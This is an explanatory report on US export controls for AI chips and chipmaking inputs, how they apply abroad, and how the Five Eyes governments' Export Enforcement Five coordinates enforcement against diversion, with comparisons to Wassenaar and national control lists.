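# Export Controls on Semiconductor Inputs and the Five Eyes Agreement on Enforcement Cooperation

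## Export controls on chips and on what is needed to make them

An export control is a rule that requires a government licence to send certain goods, software or technology abroad. Since October 2022 the United States has built up an elaborate set of these rules for semiconductors. Above certain thresholds, they cover the advanced computing chips that companies use to train and run AI models, and the servers that contain those chips. They also cover semiconductor inputs, which are the things a country would need to make such chips itself: manufacturing equipment and its components, design software, materials and technical knowledge.

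A licence requirement does little to stop a buyer who lies about where the goods are going. Someone has to check, and the buyers, brokers and warehouses are often in several countries. In June 2023 the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing partners (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) agreed to coordinate enforcement of their export controls. They have since called themselves the Export Enforcement Five, or E5.

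### What a licence depends on

Most chips and chipmaking tools are dual-use items. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, an item is dual-use if it has civilian uses but could also serve armed forces, police, terrorists or a programme to build weapons of mass destruction, according to *Export Controls—International Coordination* (Casey, 2023), a study for the US Congress. The act gave the US executive branch its first permanent, non-emergency power to regulate exports. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, uses that power to write and enforce the Export Administration Regulations.

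Under those regulations, whether a shipment needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the end user and the end use. BIS keeps a Commerce Control List on which each entry has a code. The most powerful AI processors fall under 3A090 and the computers that contain them under 4A090. BIS also sorts countries into groups. The law firm Morrison Foerster's guide to the newest chip rule, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), explains that China belongs to Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo.

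The main control on end users is the Entity List, which names foreign parties to whom exports need a special licence that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) usually refuses. According to *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*, an essay from the Washington think tank CSIS, BIS added about ten Chinese companies a year to the list between 2014 and 2018, and 264 in 2024 alone. Exports to buyers who are not on any list can also need a licence. In guidance dated 31 May, BIS (2026) reminded exporters that advanced computing chips require one if the buyer or its ultimate parent company has its headquarters in China, wherever the buyer's office or data centre is.

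End use is the hardest of the four to determine. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, US rules cover some foreign-made chipmaking equipment only if the seller has "knowledge" that it is going to certain listed companies or to an advanced-chip plant in China or another country of concern. The rules may not cover the same machine if it is sold to a plant making older chips.

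Officials either weigh an application case by case or start from a presumption of denial, which means it will fail unless the applicant can give a strong reason for approval. In a March 2026 CSIS survey, 56 percent of semiconductor and information technology companies reported average review times of more than 180 days.

An exporter can identify an item by inspecting it, but must rely largely on what the customer declares about its destination, user and use. This makes diversion possible, which means sending a controlled item to a forbidden user or country after a sale that looked lawful. Officials try to catch diversion with end-use checks, which are visits or inquiries to confirm that a buyer is genuine or that goods are where they should be.

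### Why governments restrict chips

Casey finds that US export controls since the Second World War have served three practical purposes. The most common is to keep certain foreign actors from acquiring certain goods. The government has also used controls to stop certain actors from exporting and to signal disapproval of a foreign state's actions. The chip controls mainly serve the first purpose. When BIS imposed them on China in October 2022, US officials argued that China used such chips to produce advanced military systems, including weapons of mass destruction, to speed up military planning and logistics, and to commit human rights abuses.

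By late 2026 the official reasoning had more to do with AI models. In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the rule in force since 19 November, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) warns that a company with enough computing power can train and run models that support weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation. (BIS now calls AI "Super Intelligence", following an executive order.) Chips are easier to control than finished models or research ideas, which anyone can copy at almost no cost. Processors are physical objects made in a small number of factories, and officials can count them and stop them at a border.

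Controlling these processors is difficult because hospitals, banks and online shops use them too. *Dual-Use Technology and U.S. Export Controls* (2023), from CNAS, another Washington think tank, attributes part of the problem to private companies developing most of the technology for commercial customers, so that regulators can no longer limit controls to a few military products. Beijing regards the controls as economic coercion, and critics in the United States and allied countries feared that the definition of national security would expand without limit. The CSIS researchers object more to Washington's use of licence requirements as leverage in trade talks in 2025, when it imposed them on chip design software and on ethane, a raw material for plastics, then lifted them within weeks. This matters for enforcement because a foreign government that assigns its own customs officers to an American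 control has reason to care whether the control will still exist next year.

### The supply chain, from design software to servers

A government that wants to keep advanced computing chips from a rival can act at several points, because making the chips requires a long chain of suppliers.

The chain begins with electronic design automation software. Engineers use it to lay out the tens of billions of transistors on a modern processor, which would be impossible by hand. Controls at this step can affect customers who already own the software. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security clarified its controls on software keys, the codes that unlock a program or renew the right to use it.

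Export controls also cover manufacturing equipment, the machines that deposit, pattern, etch and inspect the layers of a chip. The precision of these machines limits how small the transistors can be. Their components matter separately because a country that cannot buy a machine may try to build one, and a factory that already has the machine needs spare parts. According to Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024), BIS introduced new controls in December 2024 on 24 types of equipment and three types of related software tools, and added 140 parties to the Entity List in a companion rule.

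The materials used to make chips include silicon wafers, light-sensitive coatings, very pure gases, and metals such as gallium and germanium. A chip factory cannot run without them, and few suppliers can make them pure enough. Both the United States and China use control over these materials as leverage. CSIS notes that China began requiring licences for gallium and germanium exports in 2023.

A company that designs chips cannot make them without access to a suitable fabrication plant, called a foundry. BIS therefore puts part of the burden on foundries and on the firms that package and test chips. They must presume that an advanced logic chip is an AI data-centre chip unless they can show otherwise. Morrison Foerster reports that the November 2026 rule narrowed the ways they can do so.

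An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips mounted beside it that supply it with data. Slower memory would leave much of the processor's speed unused. BIS began controlling exports of high-bandwidth memory with the December 2024 rule.

Finished AI chips and the servers that hold them are the last stage of the supply chain. They matter most immediately because a buyer can use them without carrying out any of the earlier stages. They are also much easier to divert than the equipment used to make them, since a server fits on a pallet and any dealer can resell it. An advanced lithography machine, which prints the circuit patterns, fills a room and depends on its maker's engineers for upkeep.

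The United States does not control every step of chip production. It adopted the October 2022 rules alone, but according to CNAS, it still needed Japan and the Netherlands to limit sales of chipmaking tools to restrict China's access effectively.

### How US rules apply outside the United States

US export rules can apply to goods that have left the country and to goods that were never in it. The Bureau of Industry and Security uses the phrase "subject to" its regulations for all the items they cover. These include everything inside the United States, even cargo in transit, and all US-origin items wherever they are. They also include foreign-made goods with enough controlled US content, and certain foreign-made goods produced using US technology. Whether an item subject to the regulations needs a licence depends on its destination, recipient and intended use.

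A US-origin item keeps that status when it changes hands. Sending it from one foreign country to another is a re-export, and passing it to a new user or putting it to a new use within the same foreign country is an in-country transfer. BIS regulates both. A shipment that passes through other countries counts as a shipment to its final destination.

Under BIS's *de minimis* rule, a foreign-made product is generally outside US jurisdiction if controlled US content makes up 25 percent or less of its value. The limit is 10 percent for goods going to a few embargoed countries, such as Iran and North Korea. For example, a foreign machine worth $1 million that contains $200,000 of controlled US parts has 20 percent US content, so it would ordinarily be free of US rules if shipped to China but subject to them if shipped to Iran.

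For some goods the threshold is zero. A single controlled US-origin chip can be enough to bring certain classes of advanced chipmaking equipment under US export controls when the equipment is going to China, subject to exclusions. One exclusion covers a type of lithography equipment if the country it comes from also controls that equipment. Japan has done so since July 2023 and the Netherlands since September 2024.

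A content threshold works poorly for chips, however, because the American contribution to a foreign-made chip is often knowledge and machinery, and the chip itself contains few or no American parts. The foreign direct product rule therefore applies US regulations to a foreign-made item if it was made directly from specified US technology or software, or in a plant where an essential piece of equipment is itself the product of such technology or software. Testing equipment counts as essential. The rule has several versions, each with its own list of products and its own destinations or users. BIS relied on it heavily in October 2022. *United States Announces Export Controls to Restrict China's Ability to Purchase* describes the new controls as restricting both China's direct access to the best US chips and tools and its indirect access to US technology through foreign manufacturers.

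For example, a company in California might design an AI processor that falls under 3A090, which a foundry in Taiwan makes and a distributor in Singapore sells.

The finished chip has never been in the United States and may contain no American parts, so it would fall below the 25 percent threshold, but the foreign direct product rule still covers it. The design is US technology, and the foundry uses essential machines that derive from US technology; either fact can be enough. For advanced computing chips the rule applies to every destination, so US regulations apply when the chip leaves Taiwan. Morrison Foerster confirms that the November 2026 rule kept this worldwide scope.

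Since 19 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has required a licence to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Brazil, where it judges the risk of diversion to be higher than normal. Buyers with a US headquarters or a US parent company are exempt if the exporter meets certain reporting requirements. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licences worldwide, but BIS never enforced it and has now formally withdrawn it.

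Suppose the distributor obtains a licence to supply a data-centre company in Singapore. If it sells the chips to a different firm in Singapore, it has made an in-country transfer and needs new authorisation. If it sends them to Shenzhen, it has re-exported them to China. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) explains that since January 2026 certain AI chips have had a better chance of a licence for China if they are shipped from the United States after independent laboratory testing there, while applications to send the same chips to China from a third country still face a presumption of denial.

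The chips might also stay in Singapore while a Chinese company rents them over the internet. The November 2026 rule requires a licence if the supplier knows that a data centre will provide companies headquartered in China with more than 12 million units of total processing performance, BIS's measure of computing power. Based on published specifications, that is roughly 760 Nvidia H100s, AI processors from 2022.

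### Why enforcement stays national

These controls are all US law. The Bureau of Industry and Security states in its regulations that complying with them does not excuse anyone from complying with foreign law, or vice versa. A sale from Singapore to Shenzhen can break US rules without breaking Singapore's, or it can break both for different reasons.

International lawyers distinguish a state's power to make rules about conduct abroad from its power to enforce them there. The United States can declare the Singapore sale unlawful, but its agents cannot search the distributor's office, seize the servers or arrest the director on Singaporean soil unless Singapore agrees. US regulations reflect this limit. Congress has authorised the Commerce Department to investigate abroad and to check on buyers before and after shipment, but BIS officials must act consistently with the host country's laws "to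 the extent possible". In practice, they can visit a warehouse in Singapore only if Singapore permits it.

A competent diversion scheme exploits these limits. The distributor's false customer declaration might be stored on a computer in Singapore, the freight agent might work in Malaysia, the payment might come from a bank in Hong Kong, and the servers might end up in Shenzhen. Malaysia would be the transit country, a third country through which the diverted goods pass. Its customs officers could open the crates only if Malaysian law gave them grounds, such as a false declaration or one of Malaysia's own controls. Officials in each place would see only one part of the transaction, which might look like ordinary trade.

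The US government can act against the distributor from a distance. It can put the distributor on the Entity List, issue an order that bars it from dealing in US-controlled goods, or charge its director and wait for the director to travel to a country that will extradite. It can also press the other government. In the November 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower standing in the US control system. But only the local authorities can send an officer into the warehouse before the goods move on.

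Earlier international cooperation on export controls mostly concerned what to control. During the Cold War, most NATO members, Japan and Australia coordinated their restrictions on exports to the Soviet bloc and China through a committee called CoCom, which they dissolved in 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, has a much wider membership that includes Russia. Members agree on lists of controlled items by consensus, but Casey notes that compliance with the lists is voluntary. CSIS estimates that a new or revised control takes about three years on average. Each member licenses and investigates its own exporters, so two countries can have identical lists without knowing whom the other suspects of violations.

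### The Five Eyes

The Five Eyes partnership grew out of signals intelligence, the interception and decoding of communications. During the Second World War, the US Army and Navy each built their own links with Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, according to the US National Security Agency's *UKUSA Agreement Release*. On 5 March 1946, Britain and the United States agreed to continue their cooperation in peacetime under the BRUSA Agreement, later renamed UKUSA. The agreement was extended to Canada in 1948 and to Australia and New Zealand in 1956, according to the agency's *Declassified UKUSA Signals Intelligence Agreement Documents Available* (2010).

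Licensing offices, customs services, police and prosecutors check exporters, seize goods and bring charges, each under their own statutes, and the five governments agreed in 2023 to coordinate this work. An agreement between interception services does not give customs officers the power to open a container. Intelligence agencies also protect their sources, while prosecutors usually have to put evidence before a court and let the defence challenge it. Investigators may therefore learn from an intercepted message which freight company to look at, but prosecutors may never use that message in a case against the company.

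## What the Five Eyes partners agreed in 2023

Delegations from the five governments met in Ottawa in the last week of June 2023, sixteen months after Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The United States announced the result on 28 June. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Five Eyes Partners Agree to Formalize Cooperation on Export Control Enforcement* (2023), the partners would "formally coordinate on export control enforcement", building on their existing information sharing and other cooperation.

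The enforcement office at BIS had worked on the arrangement for months, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US, Allies Launch Export Enforcement Coordination Effort, Hoping for More Penalties* (2023). In January 2023, BIS also announced that it would hire a full-time analyst to work in Canada. Matthew Axelrod, then the US assistant secretary of commerce for export enforcement, called this the first such posting outside the United States, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie's commentary on the Ottawa announcement.

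### The commitments made in Ottawa

The delegations' most specific commitment was to make it easier to exchange information about violations, including trends in illicit buyers' methods. Suppose Canadian officers discover that a newly registered company has been buying navigation components through a freight forwarder in a transit country. If the owners close that company and register another, its name no longer helps the other four governments, but a description of the method (a new firm, a familiar forwarder, an order that does not fit the stated business) helps them recognise the replacement. The Bureau of Industry and Security did not specify which channel officials would use, how quickly a partner should answer a request, or whether it must answer at all. Each country's laws also limit what its officials can pass on.

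The wording on joint investigations is looser. The partnership will "foster" them, but no government promised to open one and the announcement mentions no standing team. Much of the appeal of a joint investigation is that agencies can coordinate searches in several countries on the same day. A diversion network might have a purchasing agent in Britain, a bank account in New Zealand and a supplier in the United States, and a search in one country would alert people in the others, who could then delete their messages.

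Coordinated enforcement actions come later in a case, when officials detain goods, impose penalties or publish a company's name. Axelrod hoped for more of all three in each of the five countries. Each country still takes its own action, but governments can choose the same target and act at about the same time. If only the United States lists a broker, the broker can quickly turn to a British supplier. BIS was presumably referring to such cases when it wrote that the partnership would "minimize gaps in enforcement".

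The governments also wanted to work more closely with companies, which BIS called a key part of countering diversion. A seller often sees the warning signs before officials do, because it knows whether the quantity fits the customer's business and whether the customer asked the usual technical questions. In September 2023 the group issued joint guidance for exporters on Russian evasion. The commitment to industry now looks weaker, at least in the US. According to Powers (2026), in the CSIS article *Mind the Gap*, the US Commerce Department is emphasising enforcement and engaging less with industry.

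BIS expected the arrangement to expand "each country's capacity" to act against evasion. Advisers to exporters took this to mean that the other four countries would enforce their controls more as the United States does. Baker McKenzie predicted stricter enforcement in all four because BIS had enforced its own rules vigorously. It thought the five might copy the staff exchanges between the US and UK offices that enforce financial sanctions, and that BIS might send officials to the other partners as it had to Canada. In WorldECR's *Five Eyes enforcement agreement ‘huge for Australian defence sector’* (2023), Amy McDonnell of the consultancy PwC in Canberra said that Australia's regulator had relied on information and awareness campaigns, while strict investigation "always took a back seat". She expected more scrutiny, including from foreign officials in Australia. These forecasts come from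 firms that sell compliance advice. The public documents of the following year mention capacity building but no exchange of staff.

### The Washington conference of September 2024

The five governments met again in Washington on 17 and 18 September 2024, for what they called their second annual conference. By then the group had adopted a name, and this time it issued a joint statement, which BIS published with its own press release.

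In the statement, the Export Enforcement Five (2024) described three kinds of cooperation as already in use. The first was exchanging "intelligence", where the 2023 announcement referred to information. This change does not show that intercepted messages now reach customs officers, because customs services use "intelligence" for any analysed information about smuggling.

The governments also wrote that they keep "each other informed" of sanctions designations and additions to the Entity List. This would be most useful before publication. A government that knows on Monday that Washington will list a distributor on Thursday can look for the distributor's shipments in its own ports before the owners reroute them. But the wording does not commit the governments to advance notice. They could satisfy it by sending a message after the listing, when the partner could already read most of the same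 information in the US government's official journal.

The third kind, harmonising export control lists, goes beyond enforcement. If a component needs a licence to leave the United States but not to leave New Zealand, a buyer can legally get it from New Zealand, however much information the partners share. The five countries' lists already have much in common through the Wassenaar Arrangement and similar bodies. The remaining differences are presumably items that each country has added on its own, for instance against Russia. The statement does not identify any entry that they changed.

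The governments also credited their exchanges on shared targets with stopping and seizing shipments that they "assessed as being procured by Russia" or by companies acting as a front for it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *‘Export Enforcement Five’ Governments Reaffirm Commitment to Robust Export Control Enforcement* (2024) adds detentions and investigations. Neither document gives the number or value of the seizures, or any port, date or company name. "Assessed" also indicates a judgement by officials, not a finding by a court. The claim is plausible, since customs services seize suspect goods every week and a partner's tip must sometimes be the reason, but outsiders cannot check it or tell how many of the seizures would have happened anyway.

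BIS said in its press release that the five partners would next improve the sharing of enforcement information, build capacity, give industry more guidance, and expand "joint investigative efforts" that lead to penalties. In 2023 the partners had only hoped to foster joint investigations, so "expand" implies that some had begun. This time, however, the target was narrower, covering violations of the partners' coordinated controls on Russia.

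In the joint statement, the Export Enforcement Five also reinforce "the requirement" for companies to uphold their commitments to corporate social responsibility and cooperate with the authorities. Companies usually make such commitments voluntarily, and a communiqué cannot make them legally binding. After September 2024, exporters had the same obligations as before under the law of each country where they did business.

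### Legal form and participants

BIS called the arrangement a "formal partnership", but no signed agreement appears to be public. There also seems to be no joint statement from the Ottawa meeting, only the US press release. None of the documents from 2023 or 2024 mentions a budget, secretariat, voting rule or dispute procedure.

The E5 therefore probably rests on a political commitment, perhaps supported by an unpublished memorandum between agencies. A treaty would normally have left a public record, because British ministers must lay any treaty that needs ratification before Parliament, and Australian ministers table theirs too. Under a political commitment, a government can refuse to share a file or open a case without breaking the law or answering to a tribunal. The advantage of this informality is that the five could start work without waiting for legislation and can change their priorities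 at the next meeting. A new government can also let the work lapse without formally withdrawing.

It is unclear who attends besides BIS, the only agency the documents name. BIS refers to the others as its "law enforcement counterparts" in the four countries. For Britain, this suggests HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax and customs authority that enforces UK export controls, but this is an inference. Licensing or foreign ministry officials may also attend, because the 2024 statement covers control lists and sanctions, which customs officers do not write.

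### Russia in the texts, and room for China

The 2023 announcement names Russia and Belarus as targets, and the 2024 joint statement names only Russia. Neither mentions China, AI chips or chipmaking equipment. *Five Eyes Partners Agree to Formalize Cooperation on Export Control Enforcement*, an item on the Ottawa meeting in the trade newsletter WTTL, remarked that the Commerce Department had avoided mentioning controls on trade with China. The omission is notable because the United States had imposed its sweeping chip controls on China only eight months before the 2023 announcement.

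The 2023 wording leaves room for targets other than Russia. The partners aimed to prevent evasion of export controls, "including by" restricting Russia's access to technology, which makes Russia one case of a wider purpose. In a 2024 US press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security went further, writing that the group's work had laid the foundation for an enduring framework to enforce export controls "more broadly". That phrase is absent from the joint statement, so it shows what Washington hoped for and not necessarily what the other four partners had accepted. Baker McKenzie had also expected the initiative to spread beyond Russia and Belarus.

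American priorities then changed under a new administration. BIS held its annual conference for exporters six months after the Washington conference, and a law firm's summary on Mondaq (2025) gave the top three enforcement priorities as "China, China and China". Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, also signalled that the US would use export controls in trade negotiations to test whether partners were aligned with its policy. American officials have probably raised China with their E5 counterparts since then, but no public E5 document records such a discussion, and none commits Australia, Canada, New Zealand or the United Kingdom to help enforce US chip controls.

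### The record since September 2024

No E5 conference, joint guidance or joint operation after September 2024 has attracted wide public attention. This is weak evidence of what the group is doing, because investigators can exchange files without announcing it, and the Australian, Canadian or New Zealand agencies may have recorded later meetings in publications that few people outside those countries read.

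The E5's absence from a British government list does not necessarily mean that the UK took no part in it. The UK government's *United Kingdom Strategic Export Controls Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists international enforcement groups to which HMRC contributes, including the enforcement meetings of four export control regimes, the World Customs Organisation and the Proliferation Security Initiative, a US-led effort to intercept shipments related to weapons of mass destruction. The list omits the E5. The same passage in the UK government's *UK Strategic Export Controls Annual Report 2024* (2025) also omits it, although British representatives attended an E5 conference during the year that report covers.

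One reported change at the US Commerce Department may have slowed the group's work. In a June 2026 briefing for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, Mark Bromley and Giovanna Maletta describe reports that the department "significantly curtailed staff-level engagement with foreign governments" in March 2025. They do not mention the E5, and the department may have made an exception for its closest intelligence partners. But BIS, which is part of the department, hosted the 2024 conference and published both sets of E5 announcements, so a general cutback in foreign engagement could easily have affected the group.

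### How the E5 compares with other forums

Casey identifies two reasons for coordinating export controls that the US Congress has stressed for decades: a control fails if the buyer can get the same goods elsewhere, and exporters in the controlling country lose sales to foreign competitors. Governments have usually coordinated for reasons like these, which concern what to restrict and have little to do with catching smugglers. The E5 instead tries to enforce existing restrictions.

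Two newer groups overlap with the Five Eyes partnership. The Global Export Control Coalition consists of nearly 40 economies that have imposed broadly similar controls on Russia and Belarus since 2022. The Group of Seven (G7) advanced economies set up an Enforcement Coordination Mechanism in February 2023 to make it harder to evade their measures against Russia.

| Forum | Members | Decision rule | Subject | Binding force |
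|---|---|---|---|---|
| E5, since 2023 | Australia, Canada, New Zealand, United Kingdom, United States | None published | Enforcement, with some work on lists | Apparently a political commitment |
| CoCom, 1949–1994 | Most NATO members, Japan, Australia | Unanimity | Lists, and exceptions for individual sales | Informal; members applied decisions through national law |
| Wassenaar Arrangement, since 1996 | 42 states, including Russia | Consensus | Lists and information on exports; some exchange on licensing and enforcement | Voluntary; members apply the lists through national law |
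| Global Export Control Coalition, since 2022 | Nearly 40 economies, including EU members, Japan and South Korea | None; each government adopts its own rules | Similar controls on Russia and Belarus | Political commitment |
| G7 Enforcement Coordination Mechanism, since 2023 | G7 countries and the EU | Agreement among members | Enforcement of sanctions and export controls on Russia | Political commitment |

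Under CoCom, if a French company wanted to sell an embargoed machine to the Soviet Union, the French government brought the case to the committee, and any other member could object. E5 governments have no such power. They can ask a partner to stop a shipment, but the partner decides. CoCom's members kept its operations largely out of public view because, Casey explains, the governments feared criticism at home. The E5 governments also say little about their group's operations, though they publicize its existence.

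Wassenaar members also discuss enforcement, and HMRC sends people to the meetings, but Russia attends too, so British officials can hardly describe a suspected Russian front company there. The Five Eyes countries already trust each other with secrets and can go into detail, which is probably the best argument for a separate forum. Baker McKenzie thought that this close security relationship might make the E5 matter even more than the G7 mechanism for companies operating in the five countries.

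The E5's small membership is a drawback for chip controls because it excludes Japan and the Netherlands. Japan, a leading maker of chipmaking equipment, belongs to every other current forum in the table and was also in CoCom. The Netherlands takes part in the G7 mechanism only through the EU.

### Is the Wassenaar Arrangement paralysed?

Supporters of smaller groups often argue that Wassenaar no longer works because it decides by consensus, which lets Russia block anything. Bromley and Maletta confirm that Russia has vetoed new entries on the control lists of Wassenaar and two other regimes, and that several major proposals at Wassenaar have failed since 2022.

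British figures suggest that "paralysed" is too strong a word, though. Members agreed 33 percent of the proposals for list changes in 2023, according to the *UK Strategic Export Controls Annual Report 2023*, and the meetings of 2024 went ahead without disruption. In December 2025, with Russia still a member, the plenary reached consensus on 40 of the technical experts' recommendations for revising the lists. The Missile Technology Control Regime is in more serious trouble. The UK government reports that it held no plenary in 2025 because its members could not agree on a chair.

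The UK government did not publish how many proposals failed, so readers cannot compare the figure of 40 with the 33 percent of 2023. It also did not describe the 40 changes. A recommendation can add an item, but it can also clarify a definition or relax a limit that ordinary products now exceed, and Russia has less reason to veto clarifications and relaxations.

The critics have a better case on semiconductors. Bromley and Maletta write that governments have used Wassenaar to discuss controls on semiconductors, quantum computers and additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing), but then adopted them as national or EU rules. Britain did this in April 2024, when it introduced controls on semiconductor and quantum technologies that several like-minded countries had also committed to adopt. Wassenaar still helped, because officials who have worked through a technical definition together are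 more likely to write the same one into their own law. But national rules cover only the countries that adopt them, so a buyer can look for a supplier in a country that hasn't adopted them.

The United States has made less use of the Wassenaar Arrangement. In March 2025 the Commerce Department reportedly restricted staff travel to its meetings. Proposals to replace the regimes have gained little support, and Bromley and Maletta take this, and the regimes' continued functioning, as a sign that members still need them. The E5 could not replace the regimes, because tips and joint investigations are of little use until a country has a control to enforce.

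## What each of the five countries controls and how it enforces

If BIS warns New Zealand and Australia that AI servers being shipped from each country to a distributor in Malaysia will probably end up in China, customs officers need a ground in their own country's law to hold the servers, even though US law covers them. In May 2026, New Zealand's control list already had entries for advanced chips and for computers and electronic assemblies. Australia was still preparing a comparable entry.

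### Chips and chipmaking tools on the national lists

Since 2024, all five countries have added semiconductor and quantum entries to their control lists, alongside like-minded governments. The rest of each list comes mostly from the multilateral regimes. Many of the new entries cover the same few items: chips that work near absolute zero, which quantum computers need; electron microscopes that can image a chip's layers; and technology for gate-all-around transistors, the type used in the newest generation of processors. The lists differ more on AI processors.

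Britain controls integrated circuits under its own code, PL9013. Strong & Herd, a trade consultancy, dates this general entry to April 2024 in its note *The Export Control (Amendment) Regulations 2025*. One part of the entry is aimed at chips "most suitable for AI training", according to *NTE 2025/06* (2025), a notice to exporters from the Export Control Joint Unit, the British licensing office. The government amended that part's technical parameters in 2025. Another amendment late that year added more dual-use entries, as Strong & Herd's *NTE 2025/30 Export Controls* reports.

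Australia's current list took effect on 1 September 2024. The Australian Minister for Defence's *Explanatory Statement, Defence and Strategic Goods List 2024* (2024) lists 278 changes, of which 231 are editorial and only 19 extend the controls. The semiconductor additions include dry etching equipment, microscopes for imaging chips, gate-all-around technology and one class of chip. That class probably covers only chips that work at very low temperatures, because New Zealand uses the same code, 3A901, for those. The government expected "minimal impact" from nearly all these entries, since Australia had no industry or exporters to affect. The new controls therefore matter mainly for goods imported into Australia and resold.

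The same revision relaxed an older multilateral entry for powerful computers by raising its threshold from 29 to 70 weighted teraflops. This unit measures arithmetic at 64-bit precision, which scientists need for simulations, but AI models mostly run at much lower precision. Some AI servers still exceed the threshold. Others use chips that omit most of the 64-bit circuitry, so they may fall below it even if they train models well. The officer in Sydney might therefore have grounds to hold the crate, but would need a technical assessment to find out.

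Australia plans to add an entry for "electronic assemblies with high performance integrated circuits" to its export control list, according to *DSGL What's New* (2026), an April presentation by Defence Export Controls, the defence department's licensing office. The 2024 list was still in force in May, according to the office's *DSGL Webinar Response to questions* (2026). Australia aims to update the list every 12 to 24 months, so the next version was due by about September 2026.

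New Zealand has moved faster. Its November 2024 list contained 278 updates, 231 of them editorial, the same numbers as in Australia ten weeks earlier. The New Zealand Customs Service's *Customs Release* (2024) says the list included national controls. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade (MFAT) then added advanced chips and computers in October 2025. It also listed masks for extreme ultraviolet lithography, the plates that carry the circuit pattern in the most advanced printing process, according to MFAT's *New Zealand Strategic Goods List (NZSGL) 2025 Explanatory Statement of Amendments* (2025).

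Lithography machines, deposition equipment and certain programmable chips followed on 31 July 2026. MFAT's *New Zealand Strategic Goods List (NZSGL) July 2026 Explanatory Statement of Amendments* (2026) clarifies how exporters should calculate a chip's total processing performance, the measure that BIS uses. MFAT also renumbered several entries, and some of the new codes, such as 3E905 for gate-all-around technology, match the American ones, which helps officials in the two countries tell whether they are discussing the same item. New Zealand can make such changes quickly because the head of MFAT approves the list under existing customs law, as MFAT's *Update to the New Zealand Strategic Goods List, July 2026* (2026) explains.

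Canada amended its Export Control List in July 2024. The new entries cover quantum computers and several of the chip technologies that Britain and Australia added that year, but apparently not AI processors. An unusual older rule, Item 5400 of the list, requires a permit to export any US-origin goods that the list does not mention elsewhere. But a standing general permit lets exporters send such goods to most countries, apparently including China, though not to a few such as Cuba and North Korea.

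The Canadian rule also depends on the goods' origin. A processor designed in California and made by a Taiwanese foundry falls under the US foreign direct product rule, but a Canadian court might well decide that its origin is Taiwan. Item 5400 is therefore a weak basis for stopping AI chips on their way to China.

The United States gives other governments a reason to copy its controls. In September 2024 BIS added many of the same quantum and chipmaking items to its own list and created a licence exception called Implemented Export Controls. It lets exporters send a listed item without a licence to a country that BIS judges to have an equivalent control on that item. A government that controls gate-all-around technology but not the microscopes gains easier access only to the technology. The exception does not cover AI processors, so it gives partners no incentive to control those.

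New Zealand was considering its own controls before the exception existed. MFAT's *Export Controls Annual Report 2024* (2025) lists a March 2024 paper to the foreign minister on "additional unilateral controls".

### Goods that are on no list

Governments can also stop exports of unlisted goods under catch-all controls. All five have some version for weapons of mass destruction, but they differ on military use. Australia's defence minister can prohibit an export by notice to the exporter if the goods may contribute to a military end use that would harm Australia's security, defence or international relations. Since 2020 New Zealand has required a permit to export almost anything to a foreign armed force, police force or militia, with exemptions for some countries and goods. Britain can require a licence for unlisted goods if the military or police of an embargoed country will use them, and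 it has a partial arms embargo on China and Hong Kong. Canada's main catch-all entry deals with weapons of mass destruction.

These powers are less useful against a commercial buyer. If a private Chinese AI company orders the servers through a Malaysian distributor, officials need evidence that the order is ultimately for a military or police user, and they may have only a suspicion.

In April 2026 Britain introduced Sanctions End-Use Controls, which deal with diversion more directly. The Office of Trade Sanctions Implementation (OTSI), a unit of the business ministry, can require an exporter to apply for a licence if it has reason to believe that a shipment to a third country is at risk of diversion to a sanctioned destination. Officials no longer have to show what the final user will do with the goods. They assess the transaction and refuse the licence if a clear risk remains.

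The Office of Trade Sanctions Implementation's *Annual Review Financial Year 2025-2026* promises "highly targeted" use of this power, case by case, and says later reviews will report the first results. The power could be effective against a front company in Central Asia that buys for Russia, but it would not help with the crate for Malaysia, because the UK has no general trade sanctions on China.

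| Country | AI processors on its own list | Catch-all powers beyond weapons of mass destruction | Licensing | Border checks and investigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Since October 2022 | Broad rules on end uses and end users | BIS | BIS, Customs and Border Protection, Homeland Security Investigations |
| United Kingdom | Under an entry that dates from April 2024 | Military use in embargoed countries; diversion to sanctioned countries | Export Control Joint Unit | Border Force, HMRC; OTSI for some trade sanctions |
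| Canada | Apparently not in the 2024 amendment | Permit rule for US-origin goods | Global Affairs Canada | Canada Border Services Agency, Royal Canadian Mounted Police |
| Australia | Planned as of April 2026 | Military use, by ministerial notice | Defence Export Controls | Australian Border Force, Australian Federal Police |
| New Zealand | Since October 2025 | Most exports to foreign armed forces and police | MFAT | New Zealand Customs Service |

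### Licensing offices, customs services and prosecutors

BIS, unusually, both issues licences and investigates violations. In 2025 it handled about 30,500 licence applications and took 62 days on average, much less time than semiconductor companies in the CSIS survey reported for their applications. Its own agents investigate, often with other federal agencies, and the Justice Department prosecutes. Wilful violations carry up to 20 years in prison. BIS can also impose civil penalties of up to twice the value of the transaction without a criminal trial, which gives companies facing them good reason to settle.

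The other four governments separate licensing from investigation. In Britain the Export Control Joint Unit, staffed by the business, foreign and defence ministries, handles licensing. Border Force checks cargo and HMRC investigates. An independent prosecutor, such as the Crown Prosecution Service in England and Wales, decides whether to bring charges, and the maximum sentence is ten years. HMRC can instead offer a compound settlement, in which the exporter pays a sum and HMRC does not refer the case. If the exporter declines, HMRC will send the file to the prosecutors.

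OTSI has had civil powers since October 2024 over breaches of trade sanctions that happen outside the UK border or involve services. For instance, it can act against a British broker who arranges for sanctioned goods to move between two foreign countries. HMRC remains responsible for criminal enforcement of trade sanctions.

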